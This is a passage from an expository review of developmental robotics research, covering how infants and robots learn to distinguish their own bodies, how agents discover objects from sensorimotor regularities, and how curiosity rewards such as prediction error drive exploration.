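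The result did not hold for premature babies. Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, expected 27 premature babies to respond more to a doctor's finger than to their own hand. Instead, the babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues 35.7% of the time with their own hand and 24.9% of the time with the finger. The team still concluded that the babies could tell self from other, and attributed the reversal to weeks of experience outside the womb. The evidence is weak because only one of four measures differed reliably, and the team had added ten infants because the result from the first 19 was borderline. A doctor also guided the baby's hand and slid it along the cheek, while the finger gave five light touches, so the babies may have been responding to the difference in touch.

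Researchers still dispute how much of the distinction between body and surroundings infants have to learn. In *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* (2019), Rochat argues that babies are not born confusing themselves with their surroundings and that learning begins with a unified self. Roboticists who cite infant research usually build machines that have to learn the distinction.

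### Motor babbling and self-models

An agent can collect the data for this by *motor babbling*, moving more or less at random and recording what follows. Pierce and Kuipers's agent did a form of this when it used random commands to recover its degrees of freedom. An agent can then use its records to learn a self-model, a model of its own body's shape and movement.

In an early and influential example from 2006, the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson had a four-legged robot learn a model of its own body. The robot moved, recorded how its body tilted, and searched in a physics simulator for bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then chose the movement for which the simulated tilts differed most between these candidates, since that movement would best distinguish them. Once it had a good candidate, it worked out how that body could walk and used the same gait in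 reality. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found another way to walk.

More recent self-models learn from pictures. The free-form kinematic self-model, published by Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson in 2025, learned the shape and movement of an arm with four joints. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) describes it as three networks. One encodes points in space, one encodes the joint angles, and the third combines the two codes to predict where the body is. The training signal is a mask, a black-and-white picture that marks which pixels show the robot. Hu and colleagues made their masks by using colour to separate the arm from a plain white background.

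Rezvani and colleagues tested colour-based masks without the white background. They built a 3D-printed arm with black links and photographed it 12,000 times. They scored each mask by dividing the number of pixels that both it and the correct mask marked as robot by the number that either marked, so a perfect mask scores 1. When the background showed leaves, pigeons or a laboratory, the colour-based masks scored between 0.15 and 0.25. The system mistook roof tiles and dark equipment for parts of the arm.

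Their fix was a network that classifies every pixel as robot or background, which raised the scores to between 0.67 and 0.71. Even then, almost a third of the pixels marked by either mask were marked by only one of them. Training the network also requires example pictures with every pixel correctly labelled, so the agent is given much of what it was supposed to discover, namely which part of the picture is its body. Rezvani and colleagues gave no figures for body models learned in front of these backgrounds.

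The experimenters measured how poor images affected the body model. Blur, random black and white dots, and electronic-style noise each raised its error three- to fivefold. After a filter suited to each kind of noise, their system's error fell to between 0.0054 and 0.0059, compared with 0.010 for a method that reused the nearest stored example. The experimenters had added the noise themselves, so they knew which filter to apply.

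### Choosing one's own body from several

The white background also ensured that the robot was the only body in the picture. By contrast, in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints moved in front of a fixed camera while a person was also in view. The learning system received no description of the robot's body and no label showing which figure was the robot.

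First, a pre-trained program called SAM 3 cut the two figures out of each picture as masks. One network then turned the robot's joint angles and heading into a short code. Another turned each mask into a code, after moving and scaling the figure to a standard position and size. The system compared the joint code with the code for each mask and took the figure with the more similar code to be the robot.

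The difficulty is to train these networks when nobody says which figure is right. Chen and colleagues relied on timing. The joint readings from one moment should fit one of the two figures in the picture from that moment, but they will rarely fit either figure in a picture from another moment. For each picture, the system blended the codes of the two masks, giving the first mask the weight

α₁ = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)]

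where s₁ and s₂ are the two similarities and τ = 0.003. The second mask received the rest. Such a small τ makes the choice sharp. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the weights are about 97% and 3%.

The system then compared the joint readings with the blended codes of 32 pictures and adjusted the networks so that the picture from the same moment matched the readings best. The person's posture has no regular relation to the robot's joints, so any weight on the person's mask makes the right picture harder to identify. Training therefore shifts the weight to the robot's mask, although no one has labelled it.

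On pictures held back from a set of 25,667, the system chose the robot in 99.69% of cases. A version that averaged the two similarities did so in 75.09%. A system could succeed on this test by learning the robot's general appearance, so Chen and colleagues also tested theirs on 9,000 simulated pictures with two identical humanoids. Their system chose the right one in 99.50% of cases, which it could do only by matching posture to joint angles. General vision-language models received the same pictures and joint angles without training for the task. GPT-5.5 picked the right humanoid 61.67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 59.44%, where guessing would give 50%.

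The accuracy of 99.69% depended on tuning. It fell to 75.38% with codes of 8 numbers instead of 16, and to 68.84% with a τ of 0.3. The best setting in this comparison also scored exactly 99.69%, which suggests that the same pictures were used for tuning and for the final test. The two humanoids never shared a scene, because the experimenters paired separate simulated samples. The method compares postures at single moments, so it would have little basis for telling the robots apart if one copied the other. Comparing movements over time would have the same problem unless the copy lagged behind.

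The chosen masks then trained a self-model. Given a point in space and the robot's joint readings and position, a network returns a density σ, which is high where the body is, and a visibility v between 0 and 1. To predict one pixel, the system takes a series of points along the camera's line of sight. Point k blocks a share b of the remaining view, and the predicted value of the pixel is a sum over all the points:

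bₖ = 1 − exp(−σₖδₖ)

pixel = sum over k of Tₖ × bₖ × vₖ

Here δₖ is the distance to the next point and Tₖ is the share of the view that earlier points do not block. The system adjusts the network until its predicted silhouettes match the masks. Because the system has images of the body in many postures, it can recover a three-dimensional shape from flat silhouettes.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this depends on picking the right figure by deliberately swapping some of the robot's masks for those of the other figure. They scored the resulting silhouettes on the same overlap scale as above. With every mask correct, the score was 0.902, the same as with the system's own choices. With 90% correct, it was 0.867, and the model began to show a faint body where the other figure stood. The score fell to 0.522 with 60% correct and 0.107 with 50%.

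The robot used the model to try to touch a small lamp in 50 positions, searching for joint angles that would bring its modelled hand to the target. In 44 of them, it got the centre of its hand within 10 centimetres, close enough to switch on the lamp. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole, it reached the target in 10 of 14 attempts. It also copied a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 3.6 centimetres, but only with external support, because the model represents the body's shape but not its physics, so it cannot help the robot balance.

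The designers gave the system SAM 3, which had already learned from other data how to separate figures from a background. There were always exactly two figures to choose from, one of which was the robot. The designers also calibrated the camera, told the system roughly how far away the body would be, grouped the joints into torso, arms and legs, and decided that standing position should not count when choosing between figures. The system learned from a fixed set of recordings, so curiosity played no part. It learned which of the two figures belonged to its joints, and then the shape of that body in each posture.

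### Touching and watching one's own body

*Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated infant on two behaviours of early infancy, touching its own body and watching its own hands. The agent has to produce the experience itself.

The infant's skin had 17,175 touch sensors. Zarifis and colleagues grouped them into 68 regions, 34 on each side, and gave the agent the average signal of each. The reward for touch had several parts:

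- 5 points for touching a region for the first time ever, and 1 point for the first time in an episode;
- for each further touch, half a point multiplied by 2 / [1 + exp(0.5(c − 10))] − 1, where c is the number of touches so far in the episode;
- 10 points when a particular hand first reaches a region, and 2 points for the first time in an episode;
- 5 points each time the number of regions touched in an episode passes 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30;
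- 10 points at the end of an episode if the two hands have touched nearly equal numbers of regions.

The rule for repeated touches works as a boredom mechanism. The agent gains almost half a point for the first repeats, nothing at the tenth touch, and loses almost half a point by the twentieth.

The agent trained for eight million steps, starting every episode in the same posture for the first half and in varied postures for the second. Afterwards it touched 32 of 34 body parts, 28 with the left hand and 30 with the right. It touched only 26 when the starting posture was fixed throughout training, and 24 when it varied throughout. Starting with a fixed posture and varying it later therefore helped, at least in this comparison.

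Zarifis and colleagues described the agent's progress as similar to that of infants. According to *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, a study of 42 babies found that at first they mainly touch the head, torso, arms and hands, then the hips and upper thighs from about 12 weeks, and the knees and feet after 20 weeks. The coverage figures for *Baby Sophia* are totals, so they do not show whether the agent followed this order.

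For hand-watching, the agent first had to learn what its hands looked like. It made random movements (motor babbling) for 10,000 steps while an image filter picked out blobs and tracked them from frame to frame. If a blob's path correlated above 0.6 with the agent's felt movements, the program classed it as a hand and stored its colour and size. The designers supplied the blob filter and the search for hands, but they did not have to specify the agent's skin colour.

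The agent was then rewarded for how many hands were visible to its two eyes, from −0.1 for none to 2 for both hands in both eyes, with small adjustments for how fast the hands moved. It practised with each arm separately for 175,000 steps and with both for 1.5 million. In the final test, the left hand was visible to the left eye in 99.6% of steps and to the right eye in 98.5%. The right hand was visible to the left eye in 0.0% of steps and to the right eye in 4.4%. The agent had learned to hold up one hand and look at it while leaving the other arm idle, although seeing both hands in both eyes would have earned four times the reward. Its random variations in movement were too small to lead it to the better solution.

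Zarifis and colleagues attributed these results to curiosity alone. The rewards for new contacts fit that description, since they fall as contacts become familiar. But the designers drew on their knowledge of what infants do when they divided the skin into named body parts and added rewards for using both hands equally and for seeing hands. Rewarding an agent for every hand in view is close to telling it to look at its hands.

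### A language model's description of its own robot

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) made a much broader claim in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, to a wheeled robot and asked it to estimate its size, how it moved, what kind of thing it was and what surrounded it. The model repeatedly received the robot's position, speed, orientation and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, a camera image and a summary of its earlier answers. The prompt avoided robotic terms, for example by calling sensors "sources of information".

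At first the model called itself a "static sensing unit", but it soon settled on descriptions such as a mobile indoor robot that avoids obstacles. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored its own answers from 0 to 5 against written criteria. The scores averaged 3.27 for what it was, 3.14 for its size, 3.37 for its movement and 2.59 for its surroundings. The score for size was generous, because the average estimate was wrong by between 41% and 56% in each dimension. The robot was 541 mm long, 226 mm high and 581 mm wide, and the model estimated 240 mm, 340 mm and 340 mm respectively.

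Without the camera, the model's score for identifying what it was fell to 1.66, and it often described itself as an inspection drone holding its position. Without the summary of earlier answers, its scores jumped between 0 and 5. Removing any other single sensor made little difference.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the system had developed self-recognition from sensorimotor experience. A simpler explanation is that the model had been trained on a great deal of text about robots. A person given the same log, with labelled speeds and distances in standard units and pictures taken from close to the floor, would probably also guess that it came from a small wheeled robot, without recognising themselves in it. The drone answer fits this explanation, because a drone is a reasonable guess for a machine that reports positions and obstacles but has no picture of the ground. The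 researchers acknowledged that the model starts with vast knowledge of the world and used this to explain why its idea of what it was shaped its idea of how it moved, rather than the reverse.

The model also could not compare a motor command with its effect, which is the usual evidence for self-recognition, because a separate navigation program drove the robot and the commands were not among the model's inputs. A better test would be to switch the log to that of another robot midway, or to put two robots in view and ask the model which one it was driving. In the closest available test, by Chen and colleagues, general vision-language models did little better than chance at choosing between two identical humanoids. Those were different models in a different setting, but the result suggests that a model can know about robots and still fail to find its own body in a picture. The experiment with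 Gemini shows that a language model can combine sensor readings over time into a plausible description of the machine that produced them.

### How body knowledge helps with objects

An agent that can predict its own body's appearance can subtract it from the scene. When a robot's arm sweeps across a table, a self-model accounts for the changes in the image that the arm causes by moving and by hiding what is behind it. Any remaining change, such as a box sliding, must come from something else. Without a self-model, the agent has to explain both kinds of change at once.

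Knowing the body also makes contact with objects more likely. Jacquey and colleagues concluded that by three or four months infants have a repertoire of well-defined actions that prepares them for reaching, grasping and later tool use. In the "sticky mittens" experiment they review, three-month-olds who could not yet grasp wore mittens with Velcro palms, which objects stuck to, in daily sessions for two weeks. These babies later explored objects more, by eye and by mouth, than untrained babies did. Chen and colleagues' humanoid similarly used its self-model to plan an arm movement through the hole in the board. The exploration system DySCOVER also progresses from body to objects.

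The boundary between body and object can still move. While the gripper holds the box, the box passes the test for being part of the body, and treating it as an extension of the arm may even help the agent push something with it. Unlike the arm, the box loses its link to the motors when the gripper opens, and it then keeps its shape and place without their help.

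## Finding objects as stable patterns in sensorimotor transitions

When a gripper moves a box and lets go, the parts of the box keep their arrangement. If a fingertip rests on one corner, a movement of a certain length and direction brings it to the next corner, and the same movement works after the box has been slid to another part of the table. *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* (Laflaquière and Hemion, 2015) uses this regularity to define objects for an agent that knows nothing about its sensors, its motors or the world.

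### Objects as networks of reliable transitions

In their definition, an object is a set of sensory states together with the motor changes that lead from each state to the others, provided that all these transitions are highly probable:

P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ) ≥ α for every pair of states i and j in the set

Here Δmᵢⱼ is the motor change that leads from sᵢ to sⱼ, P is the probability that an agent sensing sᵢ will sense sⱼ after making this change, and α is a threshold. Laflaquière and Hemion deliberately left α unspecified because it depends on how well the agent can predict in general. It should be close to 1 in a simulation without noise and lower for a robot with poor sensors. In their example, an agent that knows a bottle and sees its cap can predict that a certain movement will bring the label into view.

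The definition does not refer to edges, colours or solidity, so it works for a fingertip as well as for a camera. It assumes that objects are rigid and that the agent meets them in different positions or surroundings. In a scene where nothing ever moves, every transition is perfectly reliable, so the whole scene is a single object. Once the box has moved, the transitions within the box still hold, while those between the box and the table fail. Changes like this must also be rare compared with the agent's own movements, so that it has time to explore between them. Laflaquière and Hemion thought this realistic for a baby in bed, whose toys move while the room stays still.

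The first simulated world was a row of 150 elements with values from 1 to 10. An object of 40 elements with fixed values covered part of a random background, and the agent could slide a sensor that read three neighbouring elements. The agent explored the first scene completely and stored its transitions. The object then jumped to a random place, and the agent checked which stored transitions still held. After 350 such changes, the probability of each transition was the share of scenes in which it had held.

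The object appeared as a network of seven sensory states whose transitions had held every time. The background also appeared as an object, because it had never changed and its transitions were reliable too, except those that the moving object sometimes hid. Laflaquière and Hemion then gave the background a 5% chance of changing in each new scene. A background then lasts 20 scenes on average, so a transition learned from the first one holds in only about 6% of 350 scenes. As a result, the background's network faded, while the object's network did not change.

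A second simulation had a grid of 50 by 50 elements, three square objects that could overlap, and a sensor of 3 by 3 elements. It produced three clear networks, one for each object. The agent had a good deal of help in both simulations. A hand-made contrast filter selected which sensor readings to store, and in the second simulation the first scene never had overlaps. The agent stored new transitions only in the first scene, so it would not have stored any for an object that appeared later.

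### Proto-objects that no still image reveals

Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018) removed several of these aids in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures as a Prerequisite for the Discovery of Objects*. They called the structures their agent looked for *proto-objects*, because a stable arrangement is only one property of real objects.

Their world was a 20 by 20 grid of squares, each with the value 1, 2 or 3. At every step there was a 5% chance that all the background squares would take new random values. Two proto-objects lay on this background. Each was a connected group of squares whose values never changed. They were between 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 in size and not necessarily square. Each had a 10% chance of moving at every step, could cover the other, and was absent with a probability of 20%.

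The values inside the proto-objects came from the same random distribution as the background values. A still image of the grid therefore looks like noise everywhere, so no program that examines images one at a time could find the proto-objects. They differ from the background only in keeping their pattern from one moment to the next.

The agent saw the grid through a window of 3 by 3 squares, which gave it nine numbers. At each step it moved the window to a random position, possibly the same one, and recorded the transition: what it had seen, how far the window had moved across and down, and what it saw next. It did this 30 million times before any analysis began.

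Nine squares with three possible values each allow 19,683 different patches, too many to count transitions between all of them. The program therefore grouped similar patches into 250 states with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of typical examples. It then filled in a three-dimensional table, or *tensor*, with the probabilities p(b | a, m) that movement m leads from state a to state b. With 1,024 possible movements, the tensor has 250 × 250 × 1,024 entries, or 64 million. It can also be read as a graph, with states as points and probable transitions as links.

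### Why the links inside a proto-object are stronger

Suppose that the agent leaves the window where it is for one step. It will certainly see the same patch again if neither proto-object moves and the background does not change. Each proto-object stays in place with a probability of 0.9, the background stays the same with a probability of 0.95, and these events are independent. So

P(same patch) ≥ 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

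This is a lower bound because changes elsewhere in the grid do not affect the patch. The product has no term for proto-objects that disappear, so the bound holds only if they disappear on steps that already count as moves.

When the window stays still, the bound applies to any patch, including one in the background. Movements are predictable only inside a proto-object, where moving from one part to another also gives the expected patch with a probability of at least 0.77, since the same three conditions are enough. The background changes every 20 steps on average, so the agent meets about 1.5 million backgrounds over 30 million steps, and the same movement across the background leads to many different patches.

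The program used this difference to measure how strongly two states belong together:

similarity(a, b) = sum of p(b | a, m) over the movements m for which this probability is at least 0.3

The method ignored any combination of state and movement that occurred fewer than 20 times, and it averaged the similarities from a to b and from b to a. The threshold of 0.3 is well below 0.77, probably because a patch from a proto-object can also appear in the background by chance, and the agent cannot distinguish the two cases. The threshold is still far above 0.004, the probability of seeing any one of 250 equally common states by chance.

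### Deciding how many proto-objects there are

The program then used *spectral clustering* to divide the states into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities to give each state a few coordinates. Strongly linked states get similar coordinates, and the method groups states that lie close together.

Spectral clustering needs to know how many groups to make. To avoid supplying this number, Le Hir and colleagues had the program try different numbers and calculate the *normalised cut* for each:

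Ncut = sum over all groups of (strength of the links that leave the group) / (strength of all the links of its members)

The value stays low as long as the boundaries run between proto-objects. With too many groups, a boundary has to cut through a proto-object and break strong links, so the value rises sharply. The program picks the number of groups just before this rise, where the curve bends upwards most. For example, if the values for two, three, four and five groups were 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, it would pick three.

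It did pick three groups in the simulation. Two had dense links and matched the two proto-objects, and the third had weak links and contained the background states. When the window showed a patch from a dense group, the tensor could predict the rest of that proto-object, although the window covered only nine squares. It could not predict anything with confidence from a patch in the third group. To draw these predictions as pictures, Le Hir and colleagues used their knowledge of the window's layout, which the agent did not have.

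### Where the method fails

Le Hir and colleagues repeated the experiment under many other conditions, and these show what kind of object the method can find.

The motor commands were essential. Without them, the program knew only how often one state followed another, and the links between states were weak and evenly spread. The curve had no clear bend, and the program returned two groups, the smallest number its rule allows. This happened because the window jumps to a random place at every step, so the next patch could be almost anything unless the movement is known. When the window is on a proto-object, knowing that it moves two squares to the right makes the next patch nearly certain.

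The program also failed when the grid was crowded, counting correctly with up to four proto-objects but not with five or more. Five would cover between 125 and 245 of the grid's 400 squares if they didn't overlap, so they constantly hide parts of one another in a random order. Le Hir and colleagues expected the program to handle more proto-objects on a larger grid.

Proto-objects became harder to find the more often they moved or were absent, and the agent could not find them at all when they moved at every step. They were easier to find when the background changed often. When the background never changed, the program reported three proto-objects, and the third was the background itself. Predictions within the background were sometimes ambiguous because the window has more than 300 possible positions on the grid but there are only 250 states. Some states must therefore occur in more than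 one place, and the agent had no memory with which to distinguish those places.

Other tests concerned what counts as one object:

- When two proto-objects always moved together at a fixed distance, the program found one. From a patch of either part, the agent could predict the other part across the gap.
- When the second proto-object was a copy of the first, the program again found one. It can learn types of proto-object but cannot tell two examples of a type apart.
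- When the proto-objects were smaller than the window, it found none. Every patch that showed one also contained squares from the changing background, so no patch was stable.
- When the agent could also turn both proto-objects by 90 degrees, the program still found two, with slightly weaker links.

The result with turning is the most encouraging because it shows that the method does not need an object's appearance to stay the same. It needs only regular effects when the agent moves its sensor or acts on the object. The merging of linked parts is harder to judge. Le Hir and colleagues suggested that people might also see linked parts as one object if they lived in a world full of them, and treating them as one object is reasonable for prediction.

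The method does not scale to a real camera because the memory its tensor needs grows with the square of the number of states. Le Hir and colleagues described the method as an illustration of the mechanism and proposed replacing the k-means step and the graph with a neural network. They also suggested using several small windows side by side instead of one, which could reveal small objects and separate identical ones.

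### A robot that notices what its map cannot explain

*The initial development of object knowledge by a learning robot* (Modayil and Kuipers, 2008) describes work with a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. It assumes that the robot has already learned how its sensors and motors work, in the manner of Pierce and Kuipers, and that it can build a map of an unchanging room. *Robot Developmental Learning of an Object Ontology Grounded in Sensorimotor Experience* (Modayil, 2007) states that the researchers in fact supplied both abilities by hand. The robot treats whatever its map does not explain as an object.

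The robot's main sensor was a laser, about 40 centimetres above the floor, that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle at each degree over half a circle. The map was an *occupancy grid*, which divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that each is occupied. The robot also marked every cell that had once been rated very likely to be empty. If a later reading fell in such a cell, something must have moved there. The robot clustered these readings if they lay within half a metre of each other, and drew a circle around each cluster.

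A *tracker* then linked clusters from one moment to the next. It treated a new cluster as the same object if the circle's position and size had changed by less than one metre in total and no other cluster matched about as well. Changing these limits by 20% made little difference.

A stationary waste bin could therefore count as an object, provided that the robot had once seen its place empty. If the bin had been there from the start, the robot treated it as part of the map. A person walking past counted as an object at once, even though the outline of their legs at laser height changed with every stride.

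The method failed when two people walked towards each other and came close. Their readings merged into a single cluster, which was an equally plausible successor to both trackers. Both trackers therefore ended, and a new one began for the pair. When the people separated, this tracker followed the person on the right and the robot started another for the person on the left, so it had lost the identity of both people. The robot also had almost no *object permanence*, the knowledge that a thing continues to exist while out of sight. Modayil reported that a tracker continued through two missing scans and ended after the third.

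### Recognising things by their outline

For objects with a stable outline, the robot combined scans from different sides into a shape. Each scan gives two lines of sight that pass just to the left and right of the object, and the whole object must fit between them. The robot adjusted the estimated positions of the scans to violate these limits as little as possible. It measured the difference between two shapes in the same way, by fitting one onto the other and adding up the remaining violations. If a new shape was close enough to a stored one, it joined its class, and otherwise it started a new class, so the number of classes was not set in advance.

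To test the classes, the experimenters had the robot circle ten objects, including three chairs, three waste bins, a wheelchair and a yoga ball, on five occasions each. They named the objects in most of the recordings, and the robot had to name the rest. Using its own classes, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It did somewhat better when it compared each new shape with every stored recording, but this took more memory and computation. Without the step that aligned the scans, it did much worse.

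The remaining confusion was mostly between the recycling bin and a black garbage bin, which have nearly the same outline 40 centimetres above the floor. When Modayil and Kuipers arranged the shapes in a tree by similarity, the three waste bins formed one branch and the three chairs another. They took this as limited evidence that similar outlines can indicate similar uses, and it's hard to conclude more from ten objects.

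### Learning what pushing does

The robot learned actions by motor babbling near the recycling bin. It chose at random among nine commands, which combined driving forward, backward or not at all with turning left, right or not at all. Ten minutes gave it about 600 observations. For each quantity that it could measure, such as the distance to the bin, it looked for conditions under which a command changed that quantity reliably. It scored each candidate as

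utility = (precision × recall × repeatability)^⅓

Precision is how often the change followed when the conditions held. Recall is the share of all such changes that happened when the conditions held. Repeatability is how often the conditions still held one step later, so that the robot could continue.

The robot learned five actions. Two turned the robot so that the bin moved left or right in its view, one backed away from the bin, one approached it and one pushed it. To push the bin, the robot drove forward when the bin was at most 22 centimetres away and roughly straight ahead, which moved the bin in the direction the robot was facing. The robot did not learn to turn the bin around, because the bin slid off the robot's bumper whenever the push was off-centre.

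The choice of score mattered. Modayil also tried accuracy, the share of moments that a rule classifies correctly, and all five resulting actions were wrong. The desired change happens at few moments, so a rule that almost never predicts it is usually right. One action meant to increase the distance to the bin was to turn on the spot. Leaving out repeatability gave two adequate actions out of five.

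The robot could then work backwards from a goal. To move the bin it has to push, to push it has to be close, and to get close it has to face the bin. Modayil and Kuipers ran three tasks ten times each, and the robot succeeded in all 30 runs.

| Task | Starting distance from the goal | Final error | Average time | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the bin | 45° | 7.4° | 4.4 s | 4 s |
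| Approach the bin | 1.8 m | 4 cm | 21 s | 11 s |
| Push the bin to a set place | 2.0 m | 9 cm | 258 s | 27 s |

Pushing was slow mainly because the robot had to find a position from which the bin and the goal lay in line. To find one, it calculated what its laser would register from many imagined positions, which took 113 seconds on average, and sometimes it had to reposition itself halfway. The researchers supplied the procedure for these calculations, the list of quantities the robot could measure, the formula for comparing shapes, and the routine for circling objects. They did not test heavy objects for fear of damaging the robot, so it could not learn that some things won't move.

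### What each idea of an object leaves out

Both approaches rely on things that move against a stable background, but they draw object boundaries in different places. The table applies both to the same situations. Some entries are experimental results, and the others follow from the programs' rules.

| Situation | Le Hir and colleagues: predictable structure | Modayil and Kuipers: violation of a static map |
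|---|---|---|
| Something that never moves | Part of the background, which counts as one proto-object if it never changes | Part of the map |
| Two things side by side that move independently | Two proto-objects | One object, if the gap is under half a metre |
| Two things far apart that always move together | One proto-object | Two objects |
| Two identical things | One proto-object | Two objects of the same class |
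| Something that keeps changing shape | Nothing, or only its stable parts | An object without a shape |
| Something that appears for the first time | Nothing until its pattern has recurred often | An object at once |

The entries for neighbouring and distant things show the main difference between the two methods. Modayil and Kuipers's robot groups readings that are close together, whether or not they move together, so it merged two people who passed each other. Le Hir and colleagues' program groups states that predict one another, whether or not they are neighbours, so it joined two separate patches into one proto-object. If a ball rested against the box, the robot would treat the two as one object until someone rolled the ball away. The program would treat the ball as a separate proto-object once the agent had encountered the ball and the box in enough different arrangements.

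They also produce different kinds of knowledge. With a proto-object, the agent can recognise a pattern and predict the rest of it, but has no record of where the pattern is or how many there are. A tracker represents a particular thing in a particular place, which is what the robot needs in order to push the bin to a goal. However, the robot must start with a map, and so with a notion of space, which the agent of Le Hir and colleagues does not need.

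Neither method would find the mug glued to the table. Because the mug never moves, one method would assign it to the background and the other to the map. It can be distinguished from the paper or the box only when something pushes it.

### Acting in two different orders

A later system used pushing to find both things that move and things that don't. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2021), in *SCOD*, had a simulated robot carry out the same commands in two different orders from the same starting point and compared the final camera images. In empty space the order makes no difference. Turning left and then right leaves the robot facing the same way as turning right and then left.

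If there is a wall to the robot's right, the order of the turns matters. Turning left and then right brings the robot back to where it started. If it tries to turn right first, the wall blocks it, and the left turn then leaves it facing to the left of where it started, so the whole image is different. If there is a lightweight object on the right instead, the robot ends up facing the same way in either order, but turning right first knocks the object aside. The two final images then match everywhere except where the object was and where it is now.

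The simulator contained rooms reconstructed from real houses, and the robot was a model of the Fetch, a wheeled machine with an arm. Each test sent one joint of the arm 20 random commands, each lasting a tenth of a second. A neural network compared the two images and marked the pixels of anything that had moved.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues checked the results against 50 image pairs they had labelled by hand. For objects that moved, the overlap between the marked area and the correct one was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The system recognised immovable obstacles in 90.4% of cases and free space in 96.1%. In a house it had not seen, with new objects and a wider camera view, the overlap fell to 0.84, but the system recognised free space in 98.6% of cases. When the robot repeated the test from many positions, the results formed a map of where walls and furniture were in its way. Caselles-Dupré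 and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot, a Turtlebot, but reported only example images.

The system applies the idea of finding objects through action on a larger scale, but its designers supplied much of what the earlier agents had to discover. The network that compared the images learned from 40,000 simulator examples that included the exact outline of every object that had moved. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues defended this by citing evidence that infants can tell such images apart at one month. The simulator also put everything back in place between the two sequences, which a real arm cannot do by itself after knocking a ball off the table.

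### Who chose the experience

None of these agents was curious. Laflaquière and Hemion's agent came closest to choosing its experience, because whenever it met a familiar sensory state, it tested the transitions it remembered from there. But this routine was fixed, and the agent explored every scene completely whether or not there was anything left to learn.

The agent of Le Hir and colleagues moved its window at random, which is wasteful. Of the 324 positions the 3 by 3 window can take on the grid, 25 lie inside a square proto-object measuring 7 by 7, and 9 lie inside one measuring 5 by 5. A useful transition has to start and end inside the same proto-object. With random jumps, this happens about once in 170 steps for the larger size and once in 1,300 for the smaller, even if nothing ever hides the proto-object. This partly explains why the agent needed 30 million steps. The problem is worse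 for an agent that has to touch things to move them. In the simulated world of *COBRA* (2019), each object covered about 1.7% of the image and random actions rarely moved one, so the agent was trained to favour actions whose results its model predicted badly.

In the early tracking experiments, a person steered the real robot with a joystick. During the babbling, the commands were random, but the experimenter rearranged the scene between trials so that the robot met the bin near and far, to the left, straight ahead and to the right. Modayil and Kuipers suggested that an intrinsic reward for acquiring new actions could one day replace this help. Better rewards would not remove another obstacle they saw, which was that the robot could push the bin against a wall but could not pull it back. A single badly chosen action could therefore stop the experiment until someone moved the bin.

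## Rewarding surprise and uncertainty

Random movement is a slow way to collect experience, partly because random movements tend to cancel out. If the table-top arm takes 100 steps of one millimetre in random directions, it typically ends up about ten millimetres from where it began. Some results also require a long run of identical commands. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) report in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that a player of the video game Super Mario Bros. may have to make the same choice up to 12 times in a row to clear a wide gap. An agent picking at random among their 14 possible actions would manage this about once in 57 trillion attempts. They made the jump easier during training by repeating every choice six times.

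Standard reinforcement learning relies on this kind of randomness. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the most common rules. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random command with probability ε and otherwise takes the command with the highest expected reward. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability of command m in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, m)/α), where Q(s, m) is the total reward the agent expects after that command and α sets how random the choice is. Neither rule depends on what the agent has yet to learn. An arm that has closed its gripper on air a thousand times is as likely to do it again as to pull a drawer it has never touched, if it expects the same reward from both.

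Schmidhuber noted in 1991 that an agent can waste practice time on parts of the world that its model already predicts well, or on parts where the model is unlikely to improve. The first problem is easy to fix, and most later work on curiosity rewards deals with the second.

### Prediction error and the noisy-TV problem

The simplest curiosity reward is the error of the agent's forward model:

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

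Here ŝ′ is the predicted next sensory state, s′ is the actual one, and the bars stand for the sum of the squared differences over all the readings. Schmidhuber's 1990 system used a reward of this kind. When the arm first nudges the ball, the agent's model predicts badly and the reward is high. As the predictions improve with practice, the reward falls and the agent moves on to something else, which Schmidhuber compared to boredom.

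Suppose the table also has a small screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. A model that minimises squared error will learn to predict the average, 0.5. The true value is always 0.5 away, so the error stays at 0.5² = 0.25 however long the agent watches, but the errors for the ball and the drawer shrink towards zero. Eventually the screen gives more reward than anything else on the table, and an agent that maximises this reward will keep watching it, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*.

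Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, listed four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- the model has seen too few similar examples;
- the outcome is random;
- the model lacks necessary information or is too simple;
- training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Only the first is a reason to explore. A bunch of keys illustrates the others, although nothing about it is truly random. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) point out in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* that each key's position is so hard to predict that a robot could keep playing with the keys and ignore every other object.

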